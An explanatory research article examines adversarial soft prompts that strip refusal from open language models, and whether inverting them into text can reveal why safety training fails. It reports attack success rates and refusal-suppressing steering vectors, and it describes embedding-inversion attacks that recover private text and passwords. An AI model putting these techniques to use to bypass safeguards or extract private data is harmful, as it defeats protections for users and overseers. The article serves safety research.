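# Can inverting adversarial soft prompts into text reveal why safety training fails?

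## Soft prompts, safety training and the case for reading attacks as text

A soft prompt is a short sequence of numerical vectors that a language model receives in place of words. An optimisation program adjusts the vectors a little at a time until the model behaves as its engineers want. The technique began as an efficient way to adapt one large model to many tasks. Security researchers have since used it to attack safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Soft prompts made for this purpose are called adversarial, and on some models they can remove refusal almost completely.

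A developer can read an attack written in words and see that it relies on, say, flattery or fiction. Nobody can read an adversarial soft prompt this way, because it is a set of vectors made up of thousands of decimal numbers. This is why there is interest in inversion, which means turning the vectors back into text. If the vectors conveyed an idea that a person could write down, that idea might explain what safety training had failed to cover. But inferring from the text why the training failed requires several assumptions, any of which could be wrong even if the others hold.

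### From words to vectors

Before a language model processes text, a program cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up each token in a table and gets a row of numbers, often a few thousand long, called the token embedding. The rest of the model works only on these rows. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) writes this as h(X) = g(XW), where X marks which tokens the text contains, W is the table, and g is the rest of the model. g can process any list of numbers of the right length, even if it isn't a row in the table, and a soft prompt is a sequence of such lists.

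Turning an arbitrary vector into a token is harder than looking up a token's vector, because almost every possible vector is missing from the embedding table. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) uses this difficulty to protect system prompts, the standing instructions behind a chatbot. It replaces the system prompt with a soft prompt that has the same effect but should be nearly impossible to read if someone steals the vectors.

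Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, introduced the usual way of obtaining a soft prompt. Take an invented and harmless case: an engineer wants a model to answer every question in rhyme. She collects questions X with rhymed answers Y, puts a few vectors P in front of each question, and searches for the P that maximises

Pr(Y | P, X),

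the probability that the model gives to the rhymed answer after receiving the vectors and the question. The model's own parameters, the numbers it learned in training, stay frozen. Only the numbers in P move. For the largest model that Lester and colleagues used, with 11 billion parameters, a soft prompt of five vectors comes to 20,480 numbers. At that size prompt tuning matched the results of retraining the whole model on a standard set of language-understanding tasks, though with a hundred vectors in the main comparison. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (2025) covers later variants, some of which insert vectors at deeper layers too, but the frozen model is common to the direct methods.

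Freezing the model makes the vectors worth reading. If the model now rhymes and only P has changed, then P is responsible, and the whole difference is in those 20,480 numbers. But they can hold far more information than a text prompt of the same length. Five tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000 carry at most 75 bits, while five vectors of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits a number, can hold more than 300,000. Much of that capacity may be unused, but the information the vectors do contain might not fit into a sentence.

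### Refusal and its undoing

A model fresh from its first training on internet text has no particular habit of refusing. Developers add the habit afterwards, commonly by preference optimisation: they show the model a request with two possible responses and adjust its parameters so that the better response becomes more probable relative to the worse one. Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Honeypots*, write one version of the rule as a quantity for training to make small. With a refusal in the place of the better response, it reads

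−log σ(β · [s(refusal) − s(compliance) − m]).

Here s is the average log-probability that the model gives to each token of a response, m is a margin by which the refusal should win, β sets how sharply the rule reacts, and σ is an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity shrinks as the refusal pulls ahead. (Simko and colleagues themselves use the rule for something else, to make a model that does fail prefer a useless answer to a usable one.)

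This rule ranks responses, so the compliant answer becomes less likely but does not disappear from the model. It ranks them only for the requests in the training data, which are all made of tokens, so training on text never covers how the model should respond to vectors that match no token.

An adversarial soft prompt reverses the arrangement. Safety training holds the requests fixed and changes the parameters, whereas the attack holds the parameters fixed and changes the input. Given harmful requests x₁ to x_N, each with a compliant answer y, the attacker looks for the vectors e that minimise

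(1/N) · Σ −log Pr(yᵢ | xᵢ, e).

The attacker looks for vectors that make compliant answers likely, on average, across the requests. The objective has no term for meaning or legibility, and it does not restrict how the vectors achieve their effect. With N = 1, the attacker gets vectors for a single request. With many requests, one set of vectors has to work for all of them, and researchers call the result universal.

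Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, tested both kinds on open models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna, using a public collection of harmful requests. The attack needs access to a model's internals, so it applies to models that anyone can download and not to a chatbot behind a company's website. With vectors fitted to each request, the attack succeeded 100% of the time on every model they compared, including two with "circuit breakers", an extra defence that disrupts the internal patterns associated with harmful output. It also succeeded against a larger Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters.

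The 100% figure calls for slight caution. Schwinn and colleagues checked for success 20 times during the optimisation and counted a request as broken if any check succeeded. An automated judge decided what counted as harmful, and nobody tested whether the answers were correct. The output was at least coherent, since the models assigned a higher average probability per word to the answers they gave under attack than to their normal ones. The experiment therefore shows that the models stopped refusing, but not how much dangerous help they gave.

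The universal prompts are the more useful result for explaining why safety training fails. Schwinn and colleagues optimised one soft prompt on half of the requests and tested it on the other half. It worked on 91.6% of the unseen requests for Llama 2, and on 96.25% and 97.5% for the two models with circuit breakers. Because the same vectors were used each time and the unseen requests played no part in the optimisation, the vectors cannot contain an argument tailored to each request. They must act on something that many refusals within one model have in common. This is the main reason to think that the attack exploits a weakness in the training that somebody might be able to describe.

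A second experiment in the same work used a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. This model answered 3.6% of questions about the books correctly, against 34.5% for the original. A universal soft prompt raised the figure to 30.9% (again counting repeated attempts), although it had been optimised without access to the answers. The prompt evidently restored access to knowledge the model still had, and it seems reasonable to suspect that soft prompts restore compliance with harmful requests in the same way.

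A less exciting explanation of the universal result is that the soft prompt pushes the model into an agreeable opening, whatever the request, and the model carries on from there. This is a crude way to get the compliant answers that the objective rewards. It would also exploit a weakness common to refusals, but perhaps one with no content to decode.

### What holds for newer models

Simko and colleagues later found lower success rates when they ran soft prompt attacks on two newer models, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, each with 8 billion parameters. Averaged over four automated judges, the attacks succeeded 72% of the time on Llama 3 and 59% on Qwen 3 with no added defence, and between 26% and 52% with one of several defences in place. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 with the best defence, only 8% succeeded. However, scores varied widely between judges. For undefended Llama 3, one judge counted 98%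 of the attacks as successes, while a stricter one, which assessed whether the answer would be of practical use, counted 36%. Schwinn and colleagues counted successes more generously than this, so the drop from 100% may be due as much to the counting method as to better training.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compares the soft prompt attack with eight others on 21 downloadable models. For every model, at least one attack undid the safeguards while leaving general ability mostly intact. The soft prompt attack was seldom the best choice. On models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it raised harmfulness only mildly compared with methods that retrain the model on harmful examples. An attacker who could use any of these methods would probably choose a different one, but the soft prompt is useful for explaining why safeguards fail because it leaves the model unchanged.

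In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether adversarial soft prompts optimised on one language model also work on others. They optimised soft prompts five times on each of eight models and tried them on other models whose vectors have the same length. The soft prompts almost never worked on independently trained models, but they transferred consistently between 13 versions of a single Llama 3 model that differed only in some additional training. The strength of the attack varied a good deal between runs, even on the model it was optimised for, which Gupta and colleagues list as a limit on their conclusions.

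A short calculation by Gupta and colleagues shows that when a hostile vector fails on other models, this is no evidence that they lack the weakness it exploits. Suppose two networks compute exactly the same function, and so share every weakness, but the second stores its internal representations in rotated coordinates. A hostile text harms both equally. A hostile vector δ shifts the first network's output by w · δ, where w is the direction that the network reads out, and shifts the second's by w · (Qδ), where Q is the rotation. For a random rotation in H dimensions, the harm to the second network averages zero, and its typical size is about √(2/(πH)) of the harm to the first. With H = 4,096, that is roughly 1%. Real networks differ by more than a rotation, as Gupta and colleagues concede, but the conclusion still holds. Because the models share text as a medium, it is the natural form for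 comparing their weaknesses. It is also the form in which an attack could spread to models whose internals the attacker cannot reach.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) tested nine models against eleven attacks and found that three underlying factors accounted for 96% of the variation in success. This suggests that weaknesses are shared, but it is weak evidence because testing only nine models limits the number of possible factors, and one of the three could be that some models are more robust overall.

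### The argument in four premises

To get from an adversarial soft prompt to an explanation of why safety training fails, four things have to be true.

Reading a soft prompt as text assumes *expressibility*, meaning that some text can express the same thing as the vectors. This is a natural idea because soft prompts enter a model at the same point as words, and a person could reproduce some of them exactly by typing. But the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) cautions that a soft prompt need not correspond to any text. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) adds that the model is trained only on the points that represent tokens and learns nothing about the space between them, so it may behave erratically there.

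Measurements confirm that soft prompts lie far from the vocabulary. In *Are All Models Multimodal?* (2026), the soft prompts come from an adapter that converts recorded speech into vectors for a language model. Their distance from the vocabulary is measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. An ordinary token had a median similarity of 0.55 to 0.63 to its nearest neighbour in the vocabulary, compared with 0.11 to 0.14 for the speech vectors. Yet these vectors represented people reading aloud, which is easy to write down as text. Distance from the vocabulary is therefore weak evidence that a soft prompt can't be expressed in words, which casts doubt on the next premise.

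*Recovery* means that a method can find the text. Exhaustive search is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ texts of ten tokens. The simplest shortcut is nearest-token projection, which replaces each vector with the token whose embedding is closest. When Schwinn and colleagues did this to their attacks, the attacks stopped working. Other approaches train a second model to decode the vectors, or prompt a language model to describe them. These produce much more fluent text, but the decoder may be generating it with little influence from the vectors.

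The causal assumption is that the content of the text defeats refusal. Alternatively, the vectors may disturb the model's processing. Inputs so unlike anything in training could disable whatever triggers a refusal, and a decoder would still produce some text from them. The attacker's objective rewards both routes equally.

*Generality* means that the cause points to a weakness beyond the one attack. The universal prompts make this plausible within a model, but there is still little evidence for it across models. Researchers have already proposed explanations for why safety training fails, such as a conflict between the aims of being helpful and being harmless, and a decoded text could in principle support or weaken them.

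All four premises must hold for the decoded text to explain why the soft prompt worked. If causation fails, for example, the text may still work as an attack, which would interest attackers and defenders but wouldn't explain the soft prompt's success. No published study seems to have tested all four premises on a single adversarial soft prompt. The evidence for each premise comes mostly from easier cases: harmless soft prompts, vectors computed from ordinary text, and activations (the vectors a model computes at each layer while it processes an input).

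### Four tests for a decoded text

Suppose someone decodes the engineer's rhyming soft prompt as "Reply in rhyming couplets". There are four ways to check whether that is right, and they measure different things.

Comparing the decoded text with an original works only when the embeddings were computed from a known text. If the engineer had made her vectors by looking up the tokens of "Answer in verse", that phrase would be the correct solution, and the decoder would have come close in meaning while matching only one word. But she found them by optimisation, so no original exists, and the same is true of the soft prompts that matter here.

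One can also map the text back to vectors by looking up the token embeddings for "Reply in rhyming couplets", then measure how far they lie from the soft prompt. Judging by the speech vectors, the distance will probably be very large. That would cast some doubt on the decoder's text but wouldn't refute it, because quite different vectors can have the same effect on a model.

A third check, functional match, tests whether the text reproduces the soft prompt's behaviour. It places the text before new questions and compares the answers with those the soft prompt produces. If the soft prompt makes the model rhyme, a loose version of the check counts how many answers rhyme. A strict version compares the probabilities that the model assigns to whole outputs, usually by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the gap between two probability distributions. *Prompts have evil twins* uses this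 measure. "Reply in rhyming couplets" would no doubt pass the loose version, but anybody who had seen a few of the answers could have written that sentence without looking at the vectors, so a pass is poor evidence that the decoder extracted anything from them.

The hardest question is whether the text is causally faithful, meaning that it identifies the actual cause of the model's behaviour. Suppose the engineer took all of her rhymed answers from nursery books, and the vectors work by activating the model's representation of nursery books, which produces rhyme as a side effect. The decoded sentence would then describe the behaviour correctly but be wrong about its cause. Only an intervention can settle this. If nursery books are the cause, suppressing their representation in the model's activations should stop the rhyming, while suppressing something unrelated to the same degree should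 not. The risk of mistaking a description for a cause is greater with an attack, where the behaviour is known in advance. A decoder that returned "comply with the request" would be repeating the attacker's objective, and it could score well on functional match even though the developer would learn nothing new.

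## Recovering text from embeddings that were made from text

Researchers have had the most success turning vectors into text when the vectors were made from text. Several methods recover short passages from such vectors word for word. These results are the best reason to hope that soft prompts can be decoded. How far they support that hope depends on whether soft prompts, which are optimised rather than made from text, have the properties these methods rely on.

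### Guess, re-embed, correct

Much of this work began as a worry about privacy. Search systems often store documents as text embeddings. An encoder model turns each passage into a single vector, and passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) used a method called vec2text to show that these vectors can reveal a document's wording, although many people had assumed they revealed only its topic.

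Write φ for the encoder and e for a stored vector. The aim is to find the text x whose embedding points most nearly in the same direction as e:

x̂ = argmax over x of cos(φ(x), e).

There are far too many texts to try them all, so Morris and colleagues trained a language model on five million passages paired with their embeddings to write a passage from its embedding. The model's first guesses for 32-token passages shared about two thirds of their tokens with the originals, but none was exactly right.

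The method works because anyone who can run the encoder can check a guess. The program embeds the guess as a vector ê and computes the difference e − ê. Another trained model takes e, ê, the difference and the words of the guess, and writes a corrected passage. The program then embeds that passage and repeats the cycle. After 50 rounds, it had recovered 40.6% of the passages exactly. When it also kept several candidates in each round, choosing those whose embeddings were closest to e, it recovered 92% exactly.

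With an OpenAI encoder, the method exactly recovered 60.9% of passages about 32 tokens long but only 8% of those about 81 tokens long. Inexact recoveries could still reveal a lot. The method recovered 26% of hospital notes exactly, but it recovered 89% of the full names in the notes.

In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) reran the published models and got 94% and 8.1%, compared with the original 92% and 8%. They could not reproduce the 60.9% result because nobody had released the model trained for that length. A model trained on passages of up to 128 tokens got only 4.8% on the same short passages, so a trained inverter's performance can depend heavily on how closely its inputs resemble the vectors it was trained on.

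They also tried the method on leaked passwords. With the OpenAI encoder, it recovered 36% of the easy ones, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. With another encoder, it recovered none. The scores are modest, but knowledge of ordinary English helps little in guessing a password with arbitrary letters and digits, so the successes are good evidence that the decoder was using the vector and not just writing something plausible.

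That evidence is weaker in the newest results. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained vec2text on two current commercial encoders and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. Ignoring capitalization, it recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, and 31.6% and 18.5% from Mistral's mistral-embed. Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction and carried forward a single candidate, so the lower scores do not mean that newer encoders are safer. They also ran no control in which the decoder received the wrong vector or no vector. Health questions often follow stock phrasings, so without that control it is hard to say how much of the 47.4% came from the vector and how much from phrasings the decoder had learned in training.

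### Inversion without a dedicated decoder

Vec2text needs a new pair of trained models for every encoder. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) introduced ZSinvert, a method that removes this requirement. An ordinary language model generates possible continuations of a sentence, and the program keeps those whose embeddings lie closest to the target. The language model then generates sentences similar to the best result, and the program searches again. Finally, a correction model compares the candidates and writes a single text. Zhang and colleagues trained the correction model once, on 400 documents and one encoder, and it also worked on three other encoders.

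ZSinvert recovers the gist more reliably than the wording. Its reconstructions scored between 50 and 60 out of 100 on F1, which measures how many tokens two texts share. It reconstructed a passage about the cost of removing a 45-foot tree as a different sentence with the same height and the same price of $450.

For one encoder, GTR, the correction step raised the F1 score from 32 to 54 but lowered the cosine similarity between the recovered text's embedding and the target from 0.94 to 0.87. The uncorrected text therefore matched the vector better but the original wording less well. Zhang and colleagues could see this only because they had the original texts, whereas with a soft prompt only the vector would be available.

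Later methods need even less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN, which uses a small number of leaked vectors to fit a linear map from an unfamiliar encoder's vectors to those of a familiar one. Zero2Text needs no leaked data and fits a similar map while it searches. But every reconstruction method in the paper's comparison requires either access to the encoder or a set of texts with their embeddings, so each depends on a known process that turns text into the kind of vectors being inverted.

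### Why activations identify a text

A text embedding compresses a whole passage into one vector, so it seems natural that some information is lost. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, under conditions that standard models roughly meet, two different whole texts almost surely give a language model different activations at their last token. This holds even though many steps inside the model can turn different inputs into the same output.

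Take two different texts, s and s′, and let r(s; θ) be the activation at the last token of s in a model with parameters θ. The texts collide when

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

equals zero. If the model consists entirely of sufficiently smooth operations, h is what mathematicians call real-analytic. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, in the way that a curve drawn on paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one choice of θ for which the two texts give different activations, which rules out "zero everywhere". A model that starts from random parameters therefore has probability zero of starting at a collision. They also show that a finite number of gradient descent steps cannot squeeze a region that has volume into a set that has none, so training does not create collisions either. There are only finitely many pairs of texts up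 to a given length, so the result holds for all of them at once.

The proof treats the numbers in a model as exact, but a computer rounds them. If a model stores each activation as 4,096 numbers of 16 bits, about 10^19,700 different activations are possible. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than 10^20,400 texts of 4,000 tokens, so some long texts must share a last activation. This doesn't seem to be a problem for short texts in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about five billion pairs drawn from 100,000 prompts and found no collisions.

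Uniqueness leads to a recovery method called SIPIT. It works because these models process text from left to right, so the activation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. Suppose the vocabulary consists of "a", "b" and "c", and the hidden text is "a b". The program runs the model on "a", "b" and "c" in turn, compares each result with the recorded activation at the first position, and finds that only "a" matches. It then tries "a a", "a b" and "a c" against the activation at the second position, and only "a b" matches.

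This takes at most one pass through the vocabulary per position. For 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, that is about a million trials, compared with roughly 10^94 possible texts. In a test on 100 such prompts, SIPIT recovered every token, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. One prompt in ten was a random string of tokens, so the method evidently did not depend on the text making sense. It tolerates some error in the activations, as long as the error at each position is less than half the smallest distance between the activations that any two candidate tokens would produce there. But it needs the recorded activations for every position. The last activation alone determines the text in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way of recovering the text from it to future work.

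Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a method closer to soft prompts for the same problem. At each position, they used gradient descent to find an input vector that made GPT-2 reproduce the recorded activation, then replaced the vector with a token by testing the tokens nearest to it. This recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% when they tested up to 10,000 nearby tokens at each position instead of 2,000 and doubled the number of optimisation steps. SIPIT was more accurate and at least 27 times faster, but the slower method shows what happens to a vector that an optimiser can move freely.

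The program sometimes picked the wrong token even when the optimised vector closely reproduced the recorded activation. These failures were concentrated among commas and very common words such as "the" and "and", whose token embeddings lie close together. So even when a correct token exists, a vector slightly different from its embedding can produce nearly the same activation.

An investigator using this method could also tell a correct recovery from a failed one without seeing the original text. After choosing a token, the program runs the model on it and measures how far the resulting activation is from the recorded one. The accumulated error stayed around 10⁻¹¹ for texts recovered exactly and ended up about ten orders of magnitude higher for texts with at least one wrong token.

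### From a model's answers back to its prompt

The most visible evidence of an attack is the model's output, and this output alone is sometimes enough to recover the input. At each step, a language model produces a list of scores, one for every token in its vocabulary, and software converts them into probabilities for the next token. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a decoder to reconstruct a prompt from a single such list, and it recovered 27% of prompts to Llama 2 exactly. Most of the information about earlier words is in the probabilities of unlikely tokens, which a user who reads only the reply doesn't see.

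*GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) replaced the trained decoder with a search called SODA. At each position in the unknown prompt, SODA gives every token in the vocabulary a weight and feeds the model the weighted average of the token embeddings. Gradient descent adjusts the weights until the model's scores approach the recorded ones. SODA then takes the token with the largest weight at each position and checks that the resulting text gives the same scores.

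On a small model with 33 million parameters, SODA recovered 79.5% of random sequences of one to ten tokens. With an added term that favours fluent text, it recovered 98.1% of short extracts from the kind of children's stories the model was trained on. It produced no false positives in the main tests. When SODA had only 25 tokens of the model's reply and no scores, the rate fell to 3.6%. On texts of 15 to 25 tokens containing private details, it recovered none exactly.

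The drop from 79.5% to 3.6% reflects both a harder search and the fact that different prompts can produce the same reply. In one example from Skapars and colleagues, the model gave the same reply to a question about whether Brad Pitt had died and to a string of nonsense, so an investigator could not tell from the reply alone which prompt had produced it. A researcher who has the vectors of an adversarial soft prompt can also record every score and activation, but this extra information helps to identify a source text only if one exists.

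### Counting the texts

Every method so far searches for a text that a person or program gave to a model. Morris and colleagues argue that if the embedding of vec2text's guess matches the target perfectly, the guess must be the original, because collisions are rare. An adversarial soft prompt has no original text, so a text could match it exactly only by coincidence.

A rough count shows how unlikely that coincidence is. The Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so the number of texts of 20 tokens is

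128,000²⁰ ≈ 10¹⁰².

A soft prompt of 20 vectors, each with 4,096 numbers, is a point in a space of 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 dimensions. The 10¹⁰² texts are isolated points in that space, and because there are finitely many, they take up no volume. Even if each number is rounded to 16 bits, there are around 10^394,000 possible soft prompts, and only about one in 10^393,900 is a text.

Nothing in the attacker's usual objective makes the optimiser stop at the embeddings of real tokens. But optimisers do not pick points at random. A soft prompt that starts from the embeddings of real tokens and never moves is still a text, and an engineer could add a penalty that pulls the vectors towards tokens.

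This leaves open whether a different text, perhaps a longer one, could put the model into the same internal state as the soft prompt. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, answer a closely related question about activation steering, in which a researcher adds a fixed vector to a model's activations while it runs. They prove that, almost surely, no text produces the steered activations. The result covers vectors chosen at random and the usual kind, calculated by subtracting the average activations for one set of prompts from those for another. Someone could design a vector that forces a match at one token position, but the activations would almost surely differ at the next. The proof extends the argument of Nikolaou and colleagues and also assumes exact numbers.

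Mishra and colleagues then ran SIPIT on three small models, using one steering vector that suppresses refusal and another that gives the model an "evil" persona. SIPIT recovered the prompts from ordinary activations. With steered activations, it found no match even for the first token, for any model or prompt. When forced to choose the nearest token at each position, it mostly returned the user's original prompt, and the model responded to that prompt as it does without steering.

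A soft prompt enters only at the input, so the theorem does not directly cover it. A similar proof may well be possible, since gradient descent on the vectors uses much the same smooth operations. The experiment still points to a risk in inverting the activations of a model under attack, because the text that fits best may be the harmful request itself, with no trace of what made the model comply.

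### What continuous inputs can reach

The gap between vectors and texts also affects what a successful attack proves about safety training. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) proved that if a GPT-style transformer can take any vectors as input, then for any output vectors one chooses, there are almost always input vectors that produce them.

A simplified version of the argument looks at one layer, which turns a vector x into

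g(x) = x + f(LN(x)).

Layer normalization (LN) rescales x to a standard size before f processes it, so f(LN(x)) stays within a fixed bound however large x is. The layer then adds x itself, so its output is x + f(LN(x)). An input x produces a target y when x = y − f(LN(x)). The right-hand side always lies inside a ball around y, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some x in that ball satisfies the equation. Since each layer can reach any target, a stack of them can too.

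There are finitely many texts up to a given length, so they can produce only finitely many outputs. Vectors can therefore drive a model to outputs that no text produces exactly. Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that, in theory, safety training cannot prevent harmful output in these architectures. If so, some harmful vectors would exist after any training, and their existence alone reveals little about what a particular course of training left out.

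The theorem does not closely match the actual attack, however. It allows every input vector to vary, whereas an attacker normally keeps the tokens of the harmful request and adds vectors to them. It also does not show that the right vectors are easy to find. Schwinn and colleagues found soft prompts that worked on requests they had not optimised for, but this is a finding about trained models that the theorem does not explain. If we can learn anything about safety training from soft prompts, it is more likely to come from how easily one prompt defeats many refusals than from the existence of such prompts.

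### An exact text or a close paraphrase

The counting argument shows only that no text matches a soft prompt's vectors exactly. A text could still be a close paraphrase that conveys whatever in the vectors defeats refusal, and a close paraphrase is enough to explain a failure of safety training. For example, if an attack worked by making the model respond as if it were writing fiction, a developer would learn just as much from any sentence with that meaning as from an exact match.

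Inversion can recover much of a text's content even when no text has exactly the given embedding. Zhang and colleagues added random noise to text embeddings before inverting them. By the same reasoning as for soft prompts, the result is almost surely not the embedding of any text. Yet at a noise level of 0.01, where vec2text largely fails, ZSinvert's F1 score for GTR was 53.8, compared with 54.4 for clean embeddings. With ten times as much noise, the score fell to 32.

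Those vectors started out as embeddings of real passages, and the noise moved them only a limited distance, so there was always a nearby text to find. An adversarial soft prompt may not have a nearby text, because an optimiser has moved its vectors thousands of times in whatever direction made compliance more likely. Mishra and colleagues leave for future work the corresponding question of how close steered activations come to those of some text. Experiments have to settle whether an adversarial soft prompt has a close paraphrase, and the answer may differ between prompts.

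If we accept a paraphrase, we also lose the guarantees that make inversion trustworthy for real text. The injectivity theorem ensures that a recorded set of activations has one correct source, but it doesn't determine which of two imperfect matches is better. For example, "Reply in rhyming couplets" and "Write like a nursery book" might both be imperfect matches for the engineer's rhyming soft prompt.

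The error signal that Słowikowski and Majewski found is also of little use here. It works because a correct text reduces the error almost to zero. If no text matches the soft prompt, even the best possible paraphrase leaves an error. A researcher who sees a large error therefore cannot tell whether the search missed a good description or none existed.

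## Reading a soft prompt by its nearest words

Nearest-token projection replaces each vector in a soft prompt with its closest token. It takes less compute than any other way of getting text out of a soft prompt, because it needs no second model and no training. The result is usually gibberish, which is easy to recognise as a failure. More seriously, an engineer can choose a fluent text in advance and then train a working soft prompt that projects to it.

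### How the projection works

The usual measure of closeness is the dot product, which multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results. If E_v is the embedding of token v, a vector p becomes the token

argmax over v of p · E_v.

The program does this separately for each vector in the soft prompt. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "bank", with the embedding (1, 0), and "tree", with (0, 1). The vector (3, 2.9) scores 3 against "bank" and 2.9 against "tree", so it becomes "bank". The vector (0.1, 0.05) scores 0.1 and 0.05, so it also becomes "bank", although it is 37 times shorter and points in a different direction. Every vector whose first number is larger than its second becomes "bank". A reader who sees only the word can't tell which of these vectors it came from, or that (3, 2.9) scored almost as high against "tree".

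The dot product also favours tokens with long embeddings. If we add "river" at (2, 1), the embedding of "bank" scores 1 against itself and 2 against "river", so even a real word's embedding can be matched to the wrong word. Some researchers avoid this by using cosine similarity or ordinary distance, but a region of vectors still maps to each token. If D is the distance from a token to its nearest neighbour in the vocabulary, any vector less than D/2 from that token is more than D/2 from every other token, so it projects to that token. There are infinitely many such vectors, and the model may respond differently to each.

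### Working prompts that read as any text

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested how differently a model can behave within one of these regions. They trained soft prompts for five harmless classification tasks on GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters. For each task they also picked 62 irrelevant texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random extracts from a large text collection. They then searched for a soft prompt p that minimised

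task loss(p) + γ · ‖p − e‖² / L,

where e is the sequence of token embeddings for the chosen text, L is the number of vectors, and γ sets how strongly the text attracts them. With γ at zero, this is ordinary prompt tuning. Khashabi and colleagues mostly used 0.01, and they started each search from the embeddings of the chosen text.

| Task | Accuracy of ordinary soft prompts | Accuracy when tied to an irrelevant text | Word overlap with that text |
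|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two grades | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five grades | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

An overlap of 94% or more generally means at most one word differs. One soft prompt sorted news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy, but its nearest tokens were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another graded film reviews about as well as an ordinary soft prompt, but its nearest tokens were a line of code that keeps a number between two limits. Khashabi and colleagues call this mismatch waywardness.

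Khashabi and colleagues also tied soft prompts to correct descriptions of the tasks. Accuracy fell by about 1.5% on average, whether the text was a correct description or irrelevant. They take this as further evidence that the nearby text has nothing to do with the task. However, OpenAI had not trained GPT-2 to follow instructions, so a correct description may have been of little use to it in any form. The result might differ for a current chat model.

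Some of the imperfect projections suggest that the vectors move towards words connected with the task. In one of the texts tied to film reviews, "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep", and "terrible" is one of the five grades the model had to assign. The soft prompt with the altered word scored 53.6%, compared with 51.2% for one that projected to the text exactly. "Terrible" also appeared in the middle of the line of code. These few published examples show only that a projection can contain a clue, not how often it does.

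### Why nearby vectors can behave so differently

Khashabi and colleagues attribute waywardness partly to the regions described above and partly to the model's depth. A soft prompt enters before the first layer, so every layer can amplify a small change in its position within a region. Even a narrow region may therefore contain vectors that make the model do very different things.

Their measurements on the two-grade film reviews fit this account. Tying soft prompts to irrelevant texts lowered accuracy by 1.2% on the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) but by only 0.2% on the largest (1.5 billion). The larger versions have longer vectors as well as more layers, though, so the experiment can't separate the effect of depth from that of extra room within each region. Safety-trained chat models are usually larger still, so if the trend continues, their soft prompts would be even easier to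 tie to an arbitrary text.

Very short soft prompts were harder to manipulate. When a soft prompt of four vectors still had to do its task well, its nearest words overlapped with the chosen text by less than 60%. With 14 or more vectors, the overlap was nearly complete and accuracy fell only slightly. Reading a short soft prompt by its nearest words might therefore be safer, but only in the sense that a false reading would be harder to plant.

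### What ordinary soft prompts project to

Khashabi and colleagues set out to make misleading projections, and their experiments prove that these exist. An attacker who only wants compliant answers has no reason to add the second term to the objective. To interpret such an attack, we need to know whether projection also fails when nobody has deliberately made it misleading.

A soft prompt usually performs much worse when its vectors are replaced with their nearest tokens. Ju, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Is Continuous Prompt a Combination of Discrete Prompts?*, tested this on BERT, an older language model. On three tasks with two possible answers, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. On a news task with four possible answers, it fell to 49.6%, better than guessing but far below the soft prompt's 86%.

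Projecting a soft prompt onto its nearest tokens can fail to reveal what it does, even when a short text has almost the same effect. In one test, *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026), a research post about Google's Gemma 3 model, trained four vectors to imitate the effect of the instruction "Be concise." The vectors closed 97% of the gap between the model's output probabilities with and without the instruction. But their nearest tokens were "London" and fragments of Bengali, Chinese and Korean, all with a cosine similarity of only about 0.09.

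*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reports a similar failure. Its vectors were optimised to make a model answer in German, but their nearest tokens produced no German responses. Schwinn and colleagues' adversarial soft prompts also stopped working when they were projected, so this failure is typical of soft prompts in general. Since the same method fails even on "Be concise", their result is hardly evidence that the attacks had no meaning.

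Projection sometimes produces relevant words. In *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021), the words nearest to vectors trained for classifying images included "fluffy" and "paw" for pets and "enjoyed" for food, although the words made little sense when strung together. The soft prompts in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* had been trained for answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. Most of their nearest tokens were unrelated Romanian words, but "yes" appeared repeatedly.

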